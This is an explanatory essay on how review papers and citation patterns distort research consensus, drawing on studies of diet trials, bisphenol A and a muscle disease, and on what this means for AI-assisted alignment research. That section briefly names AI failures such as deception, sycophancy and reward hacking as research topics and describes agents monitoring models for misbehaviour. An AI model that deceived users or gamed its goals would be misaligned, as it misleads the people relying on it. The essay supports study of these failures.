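# How survey papers distort research consensus, and what that means for AI-assisted alignment research

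## Review papers, consensus and language models

A review paper, or survey paper, summarises and organises the published work on a topic instead of reporting new results. It covers primary studies, which are papers that report their own data, experiment or proof. Researchers turn to reviews when they enter an unfamiliar field, or when their own field produces more papers than anyone can read. Many of them never open most of the primary studies, so they depend on the review authors for much of what they know about the field. Review authors sometimes favour certain studies over others, restate a hypothesis as a fact, or drop the wording that limited a claim. Several research groups have measured how often this happens.

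Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, add another step between studies and the people who rely on them. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, nearly half of whom reported using some form of AI every day. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. If a review misstates what a field has found, a model may repeat the error, correct it or make it worse. This matters particularly for AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend, because models already propose and run some of that field's experiments.

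### Who chooses the studies

In a narrative review, authors choose studies by their own judgement, with no stated search procedure. *A plea for minimally biased naturalistic philosophy* quotes a frank example from Joanna Demaree-Cotton's synthesis of the literature on framing effects: "I have included all relevant studies of which I am aware." A reader cannot tell from this which studies she missed or what she counted as relevant.

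Most reviews are probably narrative. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, sorted 642,689 reviews published between 2000 and 2024, when the number of reviews grew sharply, and classed 61% as narrative. They counted a review as narrative if nothing in its title, abstract or database record marked it as another kind, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

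Baethge, Goldbeck-Wood and Mertens (2019), who are medical editors, argue in *SANRA* that narrative reviews suit broad topics, such as the general principles of treating depression, while systematic reviews are better for narrow questions, such as whether to switch antidepressants when the first one fails. They used their own six-item quality scale to score 30 narrative manuscripts submitted to the German medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, and the mean score was 6 out of 12. The manuscripts scored lowest on describing the literature search, indicating the level of evidence and presenting outcome data. Readers need this information to check a review's selection of evidence. The sample was small and came from submissions to one journal, and published reviews may do better.

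A systematic review follows a set question, search procedure and rules for which studies count. Cochrane, a non-profit network that publishes such reviews on health care, keeps a handbook of the method. One chapter, *Starting a review* (Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins, 2024), tells reviewers to fix all this in a written protocol in advance and to have at least two people select the studies independently. It warns that reviewers who already know the evidence may let that knowledge shape the criteria. The handbook's opening chapter, *Introduction* (Cumpston, Flemyng and colleagues, 2024), says that a review often takes more than two years to finish after its protocol is published. In AI research, a review that took that long would mostly describe models that few people still use.

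A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several primary studies into one estimate. It usually builds on a systematic review, but Smyth and Cunningham point out that its authors may also have gathered the studies informally. The selection is then as open to bias as in a narrative review, yet the result still looks precise. Combining studies also makes sense only if they share a method, and in computer science, where most alignment research is done, they often don't.

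The organisers of an expert consensus report first choose the experts, who then decide what the evidence shows. The National Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017) describes such a report as the evidence-based consensus of an authoring committee of experts. The closest equivalent in AI safety is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues. Over 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Its advisory panel included a nominee from each of 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU.

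Some panels vote, for example by the Delphi method, in which members answer anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) used this method in *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* to draw up a checklist for reporting consensus studies in medicine. They invited 133 people, of whom 72 agreed to take part and 51 completed the third round. To pass, an item needed the agreement of at least 80% of respondents after at least two rounds. Both the threshold and the panel have to be chosen, and Gattrell and colleagues say that researchers often don't report how they chose the panel. They recommend consensus methods for cases where evidence is "emerging, inconsistent, limited, or absent".

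### Evidence, consensus and reported consensus

Research consensus is what most informed researchers in a field accept. This can differ from what the evidence supports, so a panel can agree on something for which there is little evidence. A review paper's account of the consensus is distinct from both the consensus and the evidence, but readers easily mistake it for either.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the luminiferous aether as an example of consensus without evidence. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted this medium, which was supposed to carry light waves, although nothing they had observed supported it. They gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A reviewer who wrote in 1880 that physicists accepted the aether would have reported the consensus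 correctly, but a reader who took the sentence as a report on the evidence would have been mistaken, through no fault of the reviewer.

What review authors write can also differ from what researchers believe. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, compare a review to a subway map, which shows the landmarks and the lines between them but leaves out most of the city. They argue that review authors, in pulling a specialised area together, suppress many of its core discussions and conflicts. If so, a field can look more settled in its reviews than it does to the people who work in it. Their evidence is citation patterns around articles in the *Annual Reviews* journals, which commission reviews from invited experts. They did not ask researchers what they believed, so any conclusion about belief is inferred from citations.

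Comparing reviews with primary studies can show that the reviews overstate a result, but not whether specialists believe the overstatement. Specialists may know the result is shaky and say so to each other at conferences; someone would have to ask them to find out. If they do know, the overstatement mainly misleads outsiders. A language model is in much the same position as an outsider, since it has only what people wrote down.

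### When an omission distorts

A summary distorts a claim when it leaves out something that would change a reader's estimate of how true, general or contested the claim is. Omission alone is not a fault, since every summary leaves things out.

In an invented example, a research group trains three small language models on examples of polite disagreement, then tests whether they still give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. The rate at which they give in falls from 40% to 25% on factual questions but doesn't change on questions of opinion. The group concludes that the training "may reduce" sycophancy (the tendency to agree with a user against the truth) in small models. A second group repeats the experiment on a much larger model and finds no effect.

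A fair summary could read, "In one study, training on examples of disagreement made three small models less likely to give in on factual questions, but a second group found no effect in a larger model." This leaves out the percentages and the questions of opinion, but readers still know roughly how far to trust the claim and where it applies.

An unfair summary could be: "Training on examples of disagreement reduces sycophancy in language models." This is shorter and rests on a real result, but it omits the second study and the qualifications "may" and "small". Qualifications are words that limit a claim's certainty or scope. Readers of this summary will be more confident that the effect exists, will expect it in large models and on matters of opinion, and won't know that researchers also looked for it and didn't find it.

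A researcher could use this definition to test for distortion by giving some readers the summary and others the original papers, then asking them all how likely the claim is to hold, for which models, and how many researchers would dispute it. A consistent difference between the two sets of answers is distortion. Distortion can make a claim look weaker as well as stronger. For example, a summary that leaves out three successful replications makes a solid result look doubtful. Distortion also depends on the reader. An engineer who works only with small models and factual questions would lose little by reading the unfair sentence above, although even this reader should want to know about the second group.

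Distortion in this sense is different from errors in the studies themselves. If the first group's result was a fluke, a review that reports it with all its qualifications passes on a false finding without distorting it.

### How a literature reaches a model's answer

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, until the predictions improve. Papers and reviews in that collection influence the parameters, but the model keeps no record of which paper supplied which claim. When it answers from training alone, a user cannot easily trace a sentence back to a study. A claim that recurs across hundreds of documents will generally influence the model more than one that appears once, regardless of the evidence for either.

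With retrieval, software searches the web or a database when a user asks a question and adds the passages it finds to the model's context before the model writes its answer. The user can often see the sources. But the answer now depends on the search ranking, and a much-cited review may well rank above the failed replication that should have tempered its conclusions.

A user can also put text directly in the prompt, the input the model responds to, for instance by pasting in a survey and asking for its main findings. Retrieved passages are added to the model's input too, so both kinds of text reach the model in much the same form. The difference is that a search system chooses the retrieved passages, while a person or another program chooses the text placed directly in the prompt.

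In practice, the routes can combine in a single answer. A model summarising a pasted survey may fill a gap in it from training data, or restate a cautious sentence more confidently because the confident version was more common in that data. Tracing a distorted answer to one route requires holding the other two fixed.

### Alignment research and the models that help with it

Alignment researchers study failures such as deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a system exploits a stand-in for its goal instead of doing what the user wanted. They build tests for these failures, train models to avoid them, and try to judge whether a system is safe enough to release. In AI-assisted alignment research, models do part of this work by searching and summarising papers, ranking or proposing ideas, or running experiments.

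Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketch how people and AI agents might divide the work at an early stage of automation. Agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, would improve systems against alignment metrics, generate test environments and monitor outputs for misbehaviour. People would set the research directions and assemble the evidence into an overall judgement of safety. The sketch relies on a distinction between crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, and fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Writing code for an experiment is a crisp task, while their examples of fuzzy tasks include deciding what a research paper implies, which is a large part of reviewing.

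They add two reasons to expect trouble when models take over fuzzy work. First, studies that share assumptions or methods can all be wrong together, so a reader who counts them as independent evidence will be too confident. Agents with the same training data and parameters make such overlap more likely. Second, alignment researchers cannot safely release a dangerous system to find out whether they were right, so later experiments like those that eventually discredited the aether may come too late. They make this argument about future systems and do not measure how large the problem would be. The argument also applies less to failures that a benchmark can score.

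One system of that more measurable kind already goes from literature to experiment with little human involvement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models. Four "librarian" agents first search the web, read papers and write a shared survey. The survey's entry for each method covers the idea, when it should help and how to repeat it. Five other agents then read the survey, search the web again, rank a few candidate methods and choose one to try. This system uses all three routes, since the agents draw on what they absorbed in training, retrieve new pages and start each session by reading a survey that other agents prepared.

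The agents' best methods worked, and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had no chance to revise theirs. The agents' choices were also very uniform. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to "the dominant literature". Convergence need not be a fault, since a method may dominate because it works. On two other model failures, the agents switched methods when a different one scored better.

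The survey seems to have mattered. When the team removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, down from 29.4%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. The team ran each condition only once, so this is suggestive at best. The result also concerns how well the chosen methods scored, and a survey could improve those scores while still giving a slanted picture of what the field knows.

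In such a system, a claim passes from a primary study to a review, then to a model, and then to a decision about what to research next. In other systems, people do more of these steps themselves, such as writing the review or making the decision. But Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate, and benchmarks such as *IdeaTaste* (2026) now compare models' proposals with what researchers went on to publish. Each step needs its own evidence, because a model trained on reviews that overstate a finding may not overstate it, and a model that does overstate it may not change anyone's choice of experiment.

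## Which studies reviews cite and how that redirects attention

Reviews usually cite only some of the studies relevant to a claim. Checking whether the selection is fair requires a complete list of those studies, and in most fields people could disagree about what belongs on it. Research on diet and heart disease is a useful exception, because for one question in the 1970s there were only four relevant studies.

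### Four trials and 62 reviews

In 1961 the American Heart Association advised people who had had a heart attack to eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat. No one had tested this advice in a randomised trial. Researchers published four between 1965 and 1968. In the Oslo trial, patients on the diet had fewer repeat heart attacks and less angina than the control group, but the groups did not differ significantly in sudden deaths or overall deaths. Its author concluded that the results supported the diet. The other three trials showed no clear benefit, and their authors concluded that the results counted against the diet.

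Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, examined how reviewers used these trials between 1969 and December 1984, when an expert panel at the US National Institutes of Health recommended dietary changes to lower cholesterol. No one published comparable results from another trial in that time, so all the reviewers had the same four trials available. Leng found 62 reviews, all narrative, that cited at least one of the trials and discussed heart attacks and deaths. Leng classed 28 reviews as supportive of the diet, 17 as unsupportive and 17 as neutral, based on what the reviewers wrote about the trial results.

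If every review had cited every trial, there would have been 62 × 4 = 248 citations. The reviewers made 121. Leng calls the ratio, 121/248 or 0.49, the density of the network. It measures how much of the available evidence the reviewers used, but not whether they favoured one side, so Leng also looked at each group of reviews separately.

| Reviewers' verdict on the diet | Reviews | Citations to the Oslo trial | Citations to the other three trials | Density |
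|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 28 | 9 | 37/112 = 0.33 |
| Neutral | 17 | 17 | 29 | 46/68 = 0.68 |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 12 | 26 | 38/68 = 0.56 |
| All reviews | 62 | 57 | 64 | 121/248 = 0.49 |

Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited the supportive Oslo trial and none of the other three, and just one cited all four. The totals in the bottom row look balanced, with 57 citations of the Oslo trial and 64 of the other three combined, because neutral and unsupportive reviews made all but nine of those 64.

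Leng's reviews split even more starkly by the number of trials they cited. Twenty-seven reviews cited a single trial, always Oslo, and 23 of them supported the diet. Only five of the 35 reviews that cited two or more trials supported it.

The counts don't establish that reviewers hid evidence they disliked. Some may have known only the Oslo trial and drawn the natural conclusion from it. Others may have already believed in the diet and picked the trial that fitted. Reviewers may also have copied references from one another and so repeated each other's omissions, as Greenberg had proposed in an earlier citation study. Some of the pattern comes from how Leng classed the reviews, because a reviewer who described only the Oslo results was likely to be classed as supportive, whatever the motive. A preference for statistically significant results, which only the Oslo trial had, doesn't explain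 why the groups differed so much. Five of the 17 unsupportive reviews were also selective, leaving out the Oslo trial and citing only trials that agreed with them.

An excess of papers does not explain the selective citation, since reviewers had up to 15 years to find four trials in major journals. Leng saw no improvement over the period. The effect on doctors and on the 1984 panel is unknown. By August 2017 the supportive reviews had been cited 651 times, or about 23 times each, and the unsupportive ones 1,017 times, or about 60 times each, so the most selective group was not the most cited. Leng also warns against using the study to argue about dietary fat today, because the evidence has grown a great deal since then.

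### Selection in other fields

Researchers have argued for years about whether bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, harms people. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects*, mapped 169 publications on the question, 43 of them reviews. Of the 12,432 possible citations among these publications, 808 (6.5%) were made. Publications that concluded bisphenol A was harmful were about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as those that concluded it wasn't.

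This bias is milder than the one in the diet reviews. Authors who found no harm were not noticeably more likely to cite others who had found none, so the preference for positive results appears to have been general, whereas the diet reviewers mostly cited work that agreed with their own verdict. The cited researcher's reputation mattered more than the results. Authors were about three times as likely to cite a paper by one of the field's most-cited researchers as one by a little-cited researcher, and five times as likely to cite their own work as someone else's. Sixty of the 169 publications received no citations from the rest, while two received more than 50 each, one of them a narrative review from 2007.

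Citation bias is common but not universal. Urlings and colleagues cite their group's earlier systematic review of 52 studies of it, of which 29 found bias, 12 had mixed results and 11 found none. *Citation bias* (Gøtzsche, 2021) reports the pooled result that papers with statistically significant findings received about 1.6 times as many citations as papers without them. Gøtzsche also describes a much more lopsided case involving 38 narrative reviews that recommended physical measures against house dust mites for people with asthma. Of these, 27 cited a higher share of favourable trials than the literature contained, and only one cited a lower share. The trial they cited most had seven patients per group. Gøtzsche is not neutral, having co-written a systematic review that found such measures don't work, but the counts are easy to check.

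Reviews can also favor unsupportive trials. Of eight reviews of pneumococcal vaccines, five cited a higher proportion of the unsupportive trials than of the supportive ones. Gøtzsche suggests this is because most of the unsupportive trials were newer and reviewers like to cite recent work.

A reviewer's employer or funder may matter more than any of this. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and 29 of those 39 were written by people with ties to the tobacco industry. After adjusting for each review's quality, peer review status, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that an industry tie was the only factor associated with that conclusion, with an odds ratio of 88.4 (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5). The association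 is very strong, although the wide interval leaves its exact size uncertain. Readers could not have protected themselves by relying only on peer-reviewed or high-quality reviews. However, Barnes and Bero compared conclusions, not reference lists, so reviewers with industry ties may have cited the unfavourable studies and then dismissed them.

### What a systematic search leaves unsolved

A systematic review would have prevented much of what Leng found, because reviewers must then account for every study that meets their stated rules and can't quietly cite the Oslo trial alone. Leng's own search, with better databases than reviewers had in the 1970s, returned 244 publications. Nineteen trials looked relevant, and four qualified.

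Reviewers still have to choose the rules. Leng left out a frequently cited Finnish study because it was not a randomised trial, and a Los Angeles trial because its authors had combined people with and without existing heart disease. Both decisions are reasonable, but someone with slightly different rules would have reviewed different evidence. Readers can at least see the rules and object to them.

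Searches can also miss relevant papers. According to Gøtzsche, the review of 52 citation-bias studies omitted two relevant papers, both Gøtzsche's own, although their titles contained "reference bias" and the reviewers' search terms included a version of that phrase. Three of the included studies had cited one of the missing papers. Gøtzsche has a grievance, but the account is a reminder that a published protocol doesn't guarantee that reviewers followed it perfectly.

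Reviewers cannot cite results that nobody published. In 1978 the investigators in a Sydney trial of heart patients reported only the deaths from all causes, so even a careful reviewer in 1984 could not have found the other results. Ramsden and colleagues later recovered the rest of the data and reported in 2013 that replacing saturated with polyunsaturated fat had significantly increased deaths, including deaths from heart disease.

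A meta-analysis of the published trials doesn't solve the problem. *Misleading meta-analysis*, an article in the medical journal *BMJ*, recounts how proponents of magnesium for heart attacks used an updated meta-analysis in 1993 to argue that doctors should start giving it without delay. A very large trial called ISIS-4 then found no benefit. Seven small trials had been enough to bring the combined result to P < 0.001, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur less than one time in a thousand if magnesium had no effect. That calculation assumes the trials are a fair sample, which they aren't if small trials with disappointing results tend to go unpublished.

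Systematic reviewers can also inherit spin, wording that makes a result look better than the data justify. For a doctoral thesis in the 1980s, Gøtzsche collected trials that compared anti-inflammatory drugs for rheumatoid arthritis, and found 82 reports in which the abstract or conclusions consistently favoured one drug without justification. In 81 of them, the favoured drug was the new one. A reviewer who takes the numbers from the results section will avoid some of this spin, but a reviewer short of time, or a program that reads only abstracts, will not.

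Finally, several systematic reviews of the same question may not provide much more evidence than one. Leng cites four recent meta-analyses that found no significant effect on heart attacks or deaths when they considered the four diet trials together, but these meta-analyses largely repeat the same calculations on the same data.

### Reviews that lag behind the evidence

Reviewers can also take far too long to accept a good claim. Antman and colleagues (1992) compared the advice in 30 years of reviews and textbook chapters on treating heart attacks with the trials available at the time. For each treatment, they used cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the combined result every time a new trial comes out, to find the date by which an attentive reviewer could have known that the treatment worked.

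Drummond Rennie, who handled the paper as a journal editor, and Iain Chalmers describe the results in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (2009). Thrombolytic drugs, which dissolve blood clots, could have been shown to work 13 years before more than half of the experts recommended them even for specific cases. Fourteen reviews still left the drugs out or called them experimental seven years after the combined trials had established that they cut deaths by about 20%. For antiplatelet drugs, which stop clots from forming, the delay was ten years, and a published meta-analysis had been available for the last six. Meanwhile, some reviewers kept recommending treatments that did nothing or might have been dangerous.

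Delays like these can kill people, including patients in trials. Gøtzsche describes a related analysis of streptokinase, one of the clot-dissolving drugs. By 1973, eight trials with 2,432 patients had shown that it reduced deaths. Researchers then ran 25 more trials with another 34,542 patients, and the control groups went without the drug.

These figures are a little unfair to the reviewers. Cumulative meta-analysis was not a standard tool in the 1970s, and it is easier to say in 1992 that they could have known. The magnesium episode also shows the risk of acting as soon as the combined result crosses a threshold. Streptokinase and magnesium both crossed P < 0.001, but only streptokinase turned out to work, so a cautious reviewer would have been right about magnesium. Still, caution doesn't excuse leaving a treatment out entirely. The reviewers could have reported the trials and said that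 they were waiting for a larger one.

Rennie and Chalmers wrote in 2009 that no organisation, including Cochrane, had solved the problem of keeping systematic reviews up to date. To be both thorough and current, a reviewer has to keep repeating the same work, and few people are paid to do that.

### What happens to a paper after a review cites it

Reviews also affect the papers they include. McMahan and McFarland studied about 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016, and found that most papers lose citations when a prominent review mentions them.

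The study counts only Annual Reviews articles as reviews, which gives a clear definition but leaves out most other reviews. Reviewers pick papers that are already attracting attention, and citations to almost any paper rise for a few years and then fall, so simply comparing reviewed with unreviewed papers would have been misleading. The study's statistical model therefore gives each article its own expected curve of citations over time. It adjusts for the journal, the field, the article's length, the number of works it cites, and an estimate of how often reviewers could have cited the article but didn't. The model then measures how far citations depart from this curve, starting the year after a review. Citations from Annual Reviews articles are excluded.

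The paper uses one model to estimate the loss for two groups, with very different results. Across all articles, the model's central estimate, before it accounts for field, is that an average article can expect about 11% fewer citations in every year after its first review. Among the articles that a review did cite, the median loss is nearly 40% per review, a figure that includes differences in how sensitive each article was to a review. McMahan and McFarland say in a footnote that the estimate for all articles may be pulled towards zero by the more than 90% that no Annual Review cited, since these contain no information about a review's effect.

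In another version of the model, the effect could vary between journals but not between individual articles. The average loss was then about a third, which is much closer to the larger figure. A loss of a third or more is probably the better estimate for the papers that reviewers actually cited. The paper's figure for repeated reviews is less clear. Its text gives a loss of about 30% for an average article after a third review, but the logarithmic scale on which the model counts reviews implies about 21%.

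About 30% of reviewed papers gain citations instead of losing them, and under 4% of all reviewed papers more than double their citations.

McMahan and McFarland attribute the decline to later authors citing the review instead of the papers it covers. This is plausible, since limits on references make it tempting. But reviewers don't choose papers at random. If they tend to write about a topic just as interest in it peaks, some of the decline would have happened anyway, and it's hard to be sure that the model's adjustments remove all of it.

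### The papers that become exemplars

McMahan and McFarland drew a network of each review's reference list to see where the remaining attention goes. Each paper on the list is a point, and a line joins two papers if some other paper cites both. The line is stronger when more papers cite both. They drew each network for the seven years before the review and again for the seven years after.

Before a review, the typical network consists of several tight clusters with a few links between them. Suppose one group of researchers studies how insects spread and another studies insect genetics. Authors in each group mostly cite their own group's papers together, and only a few papers are cited alongside papers from both groups. After the review, those few papers become hubs. Authors now cite papers from each group together with a hub, and they cite papers within the same group together less often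 than before.

McMahan and McFarland measured this change in two ways. Average path length is the typical number of steps from one paper to another along the lines, with strong lines counting as short steps. Clustering is how often two papers that are each cited with a third are also cited with each other. Both fell after a review. When they matched about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles from elsewhere, the effects were small: path length fell by 0.11 standard deviations more in the reviewed areas, and clustering by 0.07. The difference in clustering had been 0.21 in a comparison with scholarly articles in general, so better matching removed about two-thirds of it. But many of the matched articles were themselves reviews in other journals, so the comparison may understate the effect of reviews in general. The result also held when they excluded every paper that cited the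 review, so the change reached authors who gave no sign of having used it.

The papers most likely to become hubs were already prominent and also linked clusters that had little else in common. For a paper in the top 5% on both prominence and bridging, the predicted increase in centrality was just over a tenth of a standard deviation. This effect is also modest, and the model leaves most of the variation unexplained. Papers that were prominent only within their own cluster were less likely to become hubs. McMahan and McFarland conclude that a field's seminal work is likely to be forgotten after a review, in favour of work that connected existing ideas.

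People who learn a field from its best-known papers may miss the evidence behind its results. A bridging paper is a good guide to how the parts of a field relate, but it may contain little of the evidence for any one part. Arguments about whether a result holds up are more likely to be in the clusters, among papers that fewer people now cite. The diet reviewers favoured one side, but a reviewer can redirect attention in this way without doing so, even while citing every relevant study.

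There is a good case for accepting this loss. Specialists write mostly for each other, and without a review many outsiders would never find their work or understand why it matters. After a review, the networks became denser overall, and groups that had ignored each other began to appear in the same reference lists. After a 1997 review of climate assessment models, for example, authors more often cited research on the atmosphere alongside models of economic and political change. A newcomer who reads one review at least hears of a hundred papers, more than most would get through by reading the papers themselves. The loss mainly affects readers who stop at the review and people who later rely on them.

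### Concentration in large fields

Attention also settles on a few papers for reasons other than reviews. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 fields. They found that the more papers a field publishes in a year, the more its authors cite papers that are already famous.

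Citations in electrical engineering became more concentrated as the field grew. When it published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the share of the least-cited half had fallen from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. The ranking of the most-cited papers also changes less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans compared each year's list of a field's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000.

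They suggest two reasons. Readers with too many papers to get through judge each new one by its relation to work they already know, and authors respond by presenting their ideas as additions to that work. New ideas also compete with each other, so few hold attention long enough to spread. In small fields, papers that eventually joined the top 0.1% typically took nine years to get there. In the largest fields, papers that got there typically took less than a year, but far more never did.

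Large fields are usually also old ones, and an old field might settle on a few classics whatever its size. In the paper's *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans try to separate the effects of size and age. When they control for calendar year and differences between fields, a tenfold increase in papers goes with a rise of 0.09 in the correlation, about as much as 15 years of ageing. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would then add about 0.18, compared with 0.49 in the raw data, so size still seems to matter, but less than the headline figures suggest. Individual researchers also change their citing habits as their field grows, so the trend isn't just due to younger researchers citing differently.

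Chu and Evans count all citations alike, so none of this depends on reviews. But people need reviews most in a field with 100,000 new papers a year, where a reviewer has to leave out nearly everything. A person or language model that then picks references by citation count will widen the citation lead of the most-cited papers.

Artificial intelligence is among the ten largest fields in Chu and Evans's data, but it is unclear how far the results apply to alignment research. The data end in 2014, before most of that research existed. Both this study and McMahan and McFarland's also use the Web of Science, which McMahan and McFarland say omits conference proceedings, where AI researchers publish much of their best-known work.

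### What citation counts can't show

From 1982 until at least the end of Chu and Evans's data, the most-cited paper in molecular biology each year was a 1976 description of a method for measuring protein. Biologists cite it because they used the method, so its rank is not evidence of what they believe. Chu and Evans acknowledge that no one would call molecular biology stagnant because the same paper stayed at the top.

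Authors also cite papers they disagree with. Three of the reviews that didn't support the diet cited only the Oslo trial. Its author had recommended the diet, but the review authors interpreted the results differently. Counting citations would have misclassified these three reviews as supportive. Some authors also cite papers they haven't read. Leng quotes an estimate that people read only about 20% of the works they cite. If that's even roughly right, many citations reflect someone else's judgment about what was worth citing.

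A fall in citations is just as ambiguous. Researchers may have forgotten the papers that lose a third of their citations after a review, or they may have accepted the findings so completely that they no longer cite a source. McMahan and McFarland argue that the changes in the networks fit a selective reshaping of the field better than a uniform move towards settled fact. That evidence concerns whole fields, so finding out which happened to a particular paper would require reading what later authors wrote about its claims.

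## How repeated citation turns a hypothesis into accepted fact

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced how a claim about a muscle disease spread from paper to paper. Many researchers treated the claim as likely or established, although six of the ten primary studies Greenberg compared weakened or refuted it.

### One claim in 242 papers

β amyloid is a protein known for its part in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease. According to the claim, the muscle fibres of people with sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, also produce β amyloid and are injured by it. The claim had influenced both research and treatment trials.

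Greenberg searched PubMed, the main index of medical papers, and found 766 English-language papers that might mention the claim. Of these, 242 discussed β amyloid or the molecules it comes from in connection with the disease. He copied out every statement about the claim and the 675 citations attached to those statements. He sorted the papers into primary studies, reviews, experiments on animals or cell cultures, and everything else. He also classified each citation by whether the sentence around it supported the claim (636), was neutral (18) or criticised it (21). Anthony Amato, also at Harvard Medical School, checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all the primary studies.

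Four of the ten primary studies supported the claim. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. None gave proper figures for how many muscle fibres were affected. Three of the six critical studies came from other laboratories. They covered 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven patients had five or fewer affected fibres, in tissue samples that typically contain thousands.

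The four supportive studies received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, and the six critical ones received 6%, or about two each. The laboratory's reputation doesn't explain the gap, because the same laboratory wrote two of the critical papers. One of those reported that immune cells invading the muscle produced β amyloid, and that this also happened in other inflammatory muscle diseases. Its authors never cited this finding again, though they cited other primary studies of β amyloid 104 times.

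Researchers who built animal and cell models of the disease were just as selective. They engineered mice or cells to overproduce the precursor of β amyloid, and had to argue that this resembled the disease in patients. In 17 such papers, 31 of the 32 citations to primary studies went to the four supportive ones. Later authors could cite the models as further support, although an experiment on engineered mice can't show whether patients' muscles contain the protein.

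### How citation paths multiply

A citation path is a chain of citations leading from one paper back to another. If paper A cites B, and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B.

Suppose a review cites one study for a claim, ten papers cite the review for it, and five later papers each cite all ten. There are now 61 citation paths to the study: one from the review, one from each of the ten papers, and ten from each of the last five. If the review and the 15 papers had all cited the study directly, there would be only 16. All 61 paths start at the review or pass through it, and only the original study has any data. A reader who opens one of the last five papers will see ten references for the claim and could easily mistake them for ten pieces of evidence. One more paper citing all five would add only five citations but 50 more paths to the study.

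Greenberg calls this amplification, because apparent support for a claim grows through citations to papers that contain no data on it. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. By the end of that period, the critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths, although no one had published a rebuttal of the critical studies.

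A single review from 2001 lay on 63% of all the citation paths, and four reviews by one research group lay on 95%. For papers picked at random, the shares were 2% for one paper and 8% for four.

The path totals are less damning than they sound. Paths multiply in any literature where authors cite intermediaries, whether or not the claim is true, so the 220,553 paths don't represent that many separate decisions to believe it. The concentration of the paths matters more, because it means that nearly the whole literature depended on how one group of review authors had read the evidence. If their four reviews had described the critical studies fairly, most later authors could have learned of those studies just by reading a review.

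Greenberg also simulated what would have happened without the bias. He scored each paper's authority with a method like those search engines use to rank web pages. A paper scores highly if it is cited by papers that also cite other high-scoring papers. In the real network, the top ten papers all endorsed the claim. They were the four supportive studies, five papers on animal or cell models, and one review. In the simulation, every author who supported the claim also cited comparable critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected studies then became authorities.

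This result follows partly from the method, since authority here is calculated from citations and the simulation adds citations. The simulation still shows that selective citation was enough to keep the critical studies obscure. It does not show whether researchers would have changed their minds after reading them, so it cannot support Greenberg's claim that belief would have been balanced.

He suspects that many authors didn't know about the critical studies. Scientists who find no effect have little more to write about, so they rarely cite the result again, whereas a positive finding leads to further papers. He also suggests that the claim spread as an information cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view because it benefits them more than acting on what they know themselves. A researcher who accepts the field's favoured hypothesis will find it easier to publish and win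 grants.

### Changes of meaning along the way

Amplification can spread a claim without altering it. But some authors also changed what their sources had reported.

Greenberg calls one such change citation diversion: citing a paper but giving its content a different meaning. One of the critical studies found neither β amyloid nor its precursor in three of five patients, and found them in only a "few fibres" in the other two. Three later papers cited this study as confirming the claim. Within ten years, those three citations had grown into 7,848 supportive paths. The critical studies received very few other citations.

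Another change, citation transmutation, turns a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. Greenberg's example concerns when β amyloid builds up in diseased muscle. The protein could be causing the disease if it builds up before anything else goes wrong, but it may be a by-product if it appears later. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before the small cavities that form in diseased fibres, though no one had done a new experiment in between.

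Twenty-seven papers made the claim about timing and gave 37 citations for it. Greenberg calls nine of these dead-end citations because the cited papers contained no statement about timing. One paper cited three of its authors' own papers for the claim that their "previous studies demonstrated" that changes in the precursor protein came first. Two of the three had only proposed this as a hypothesis, and the third had not mentioned it.

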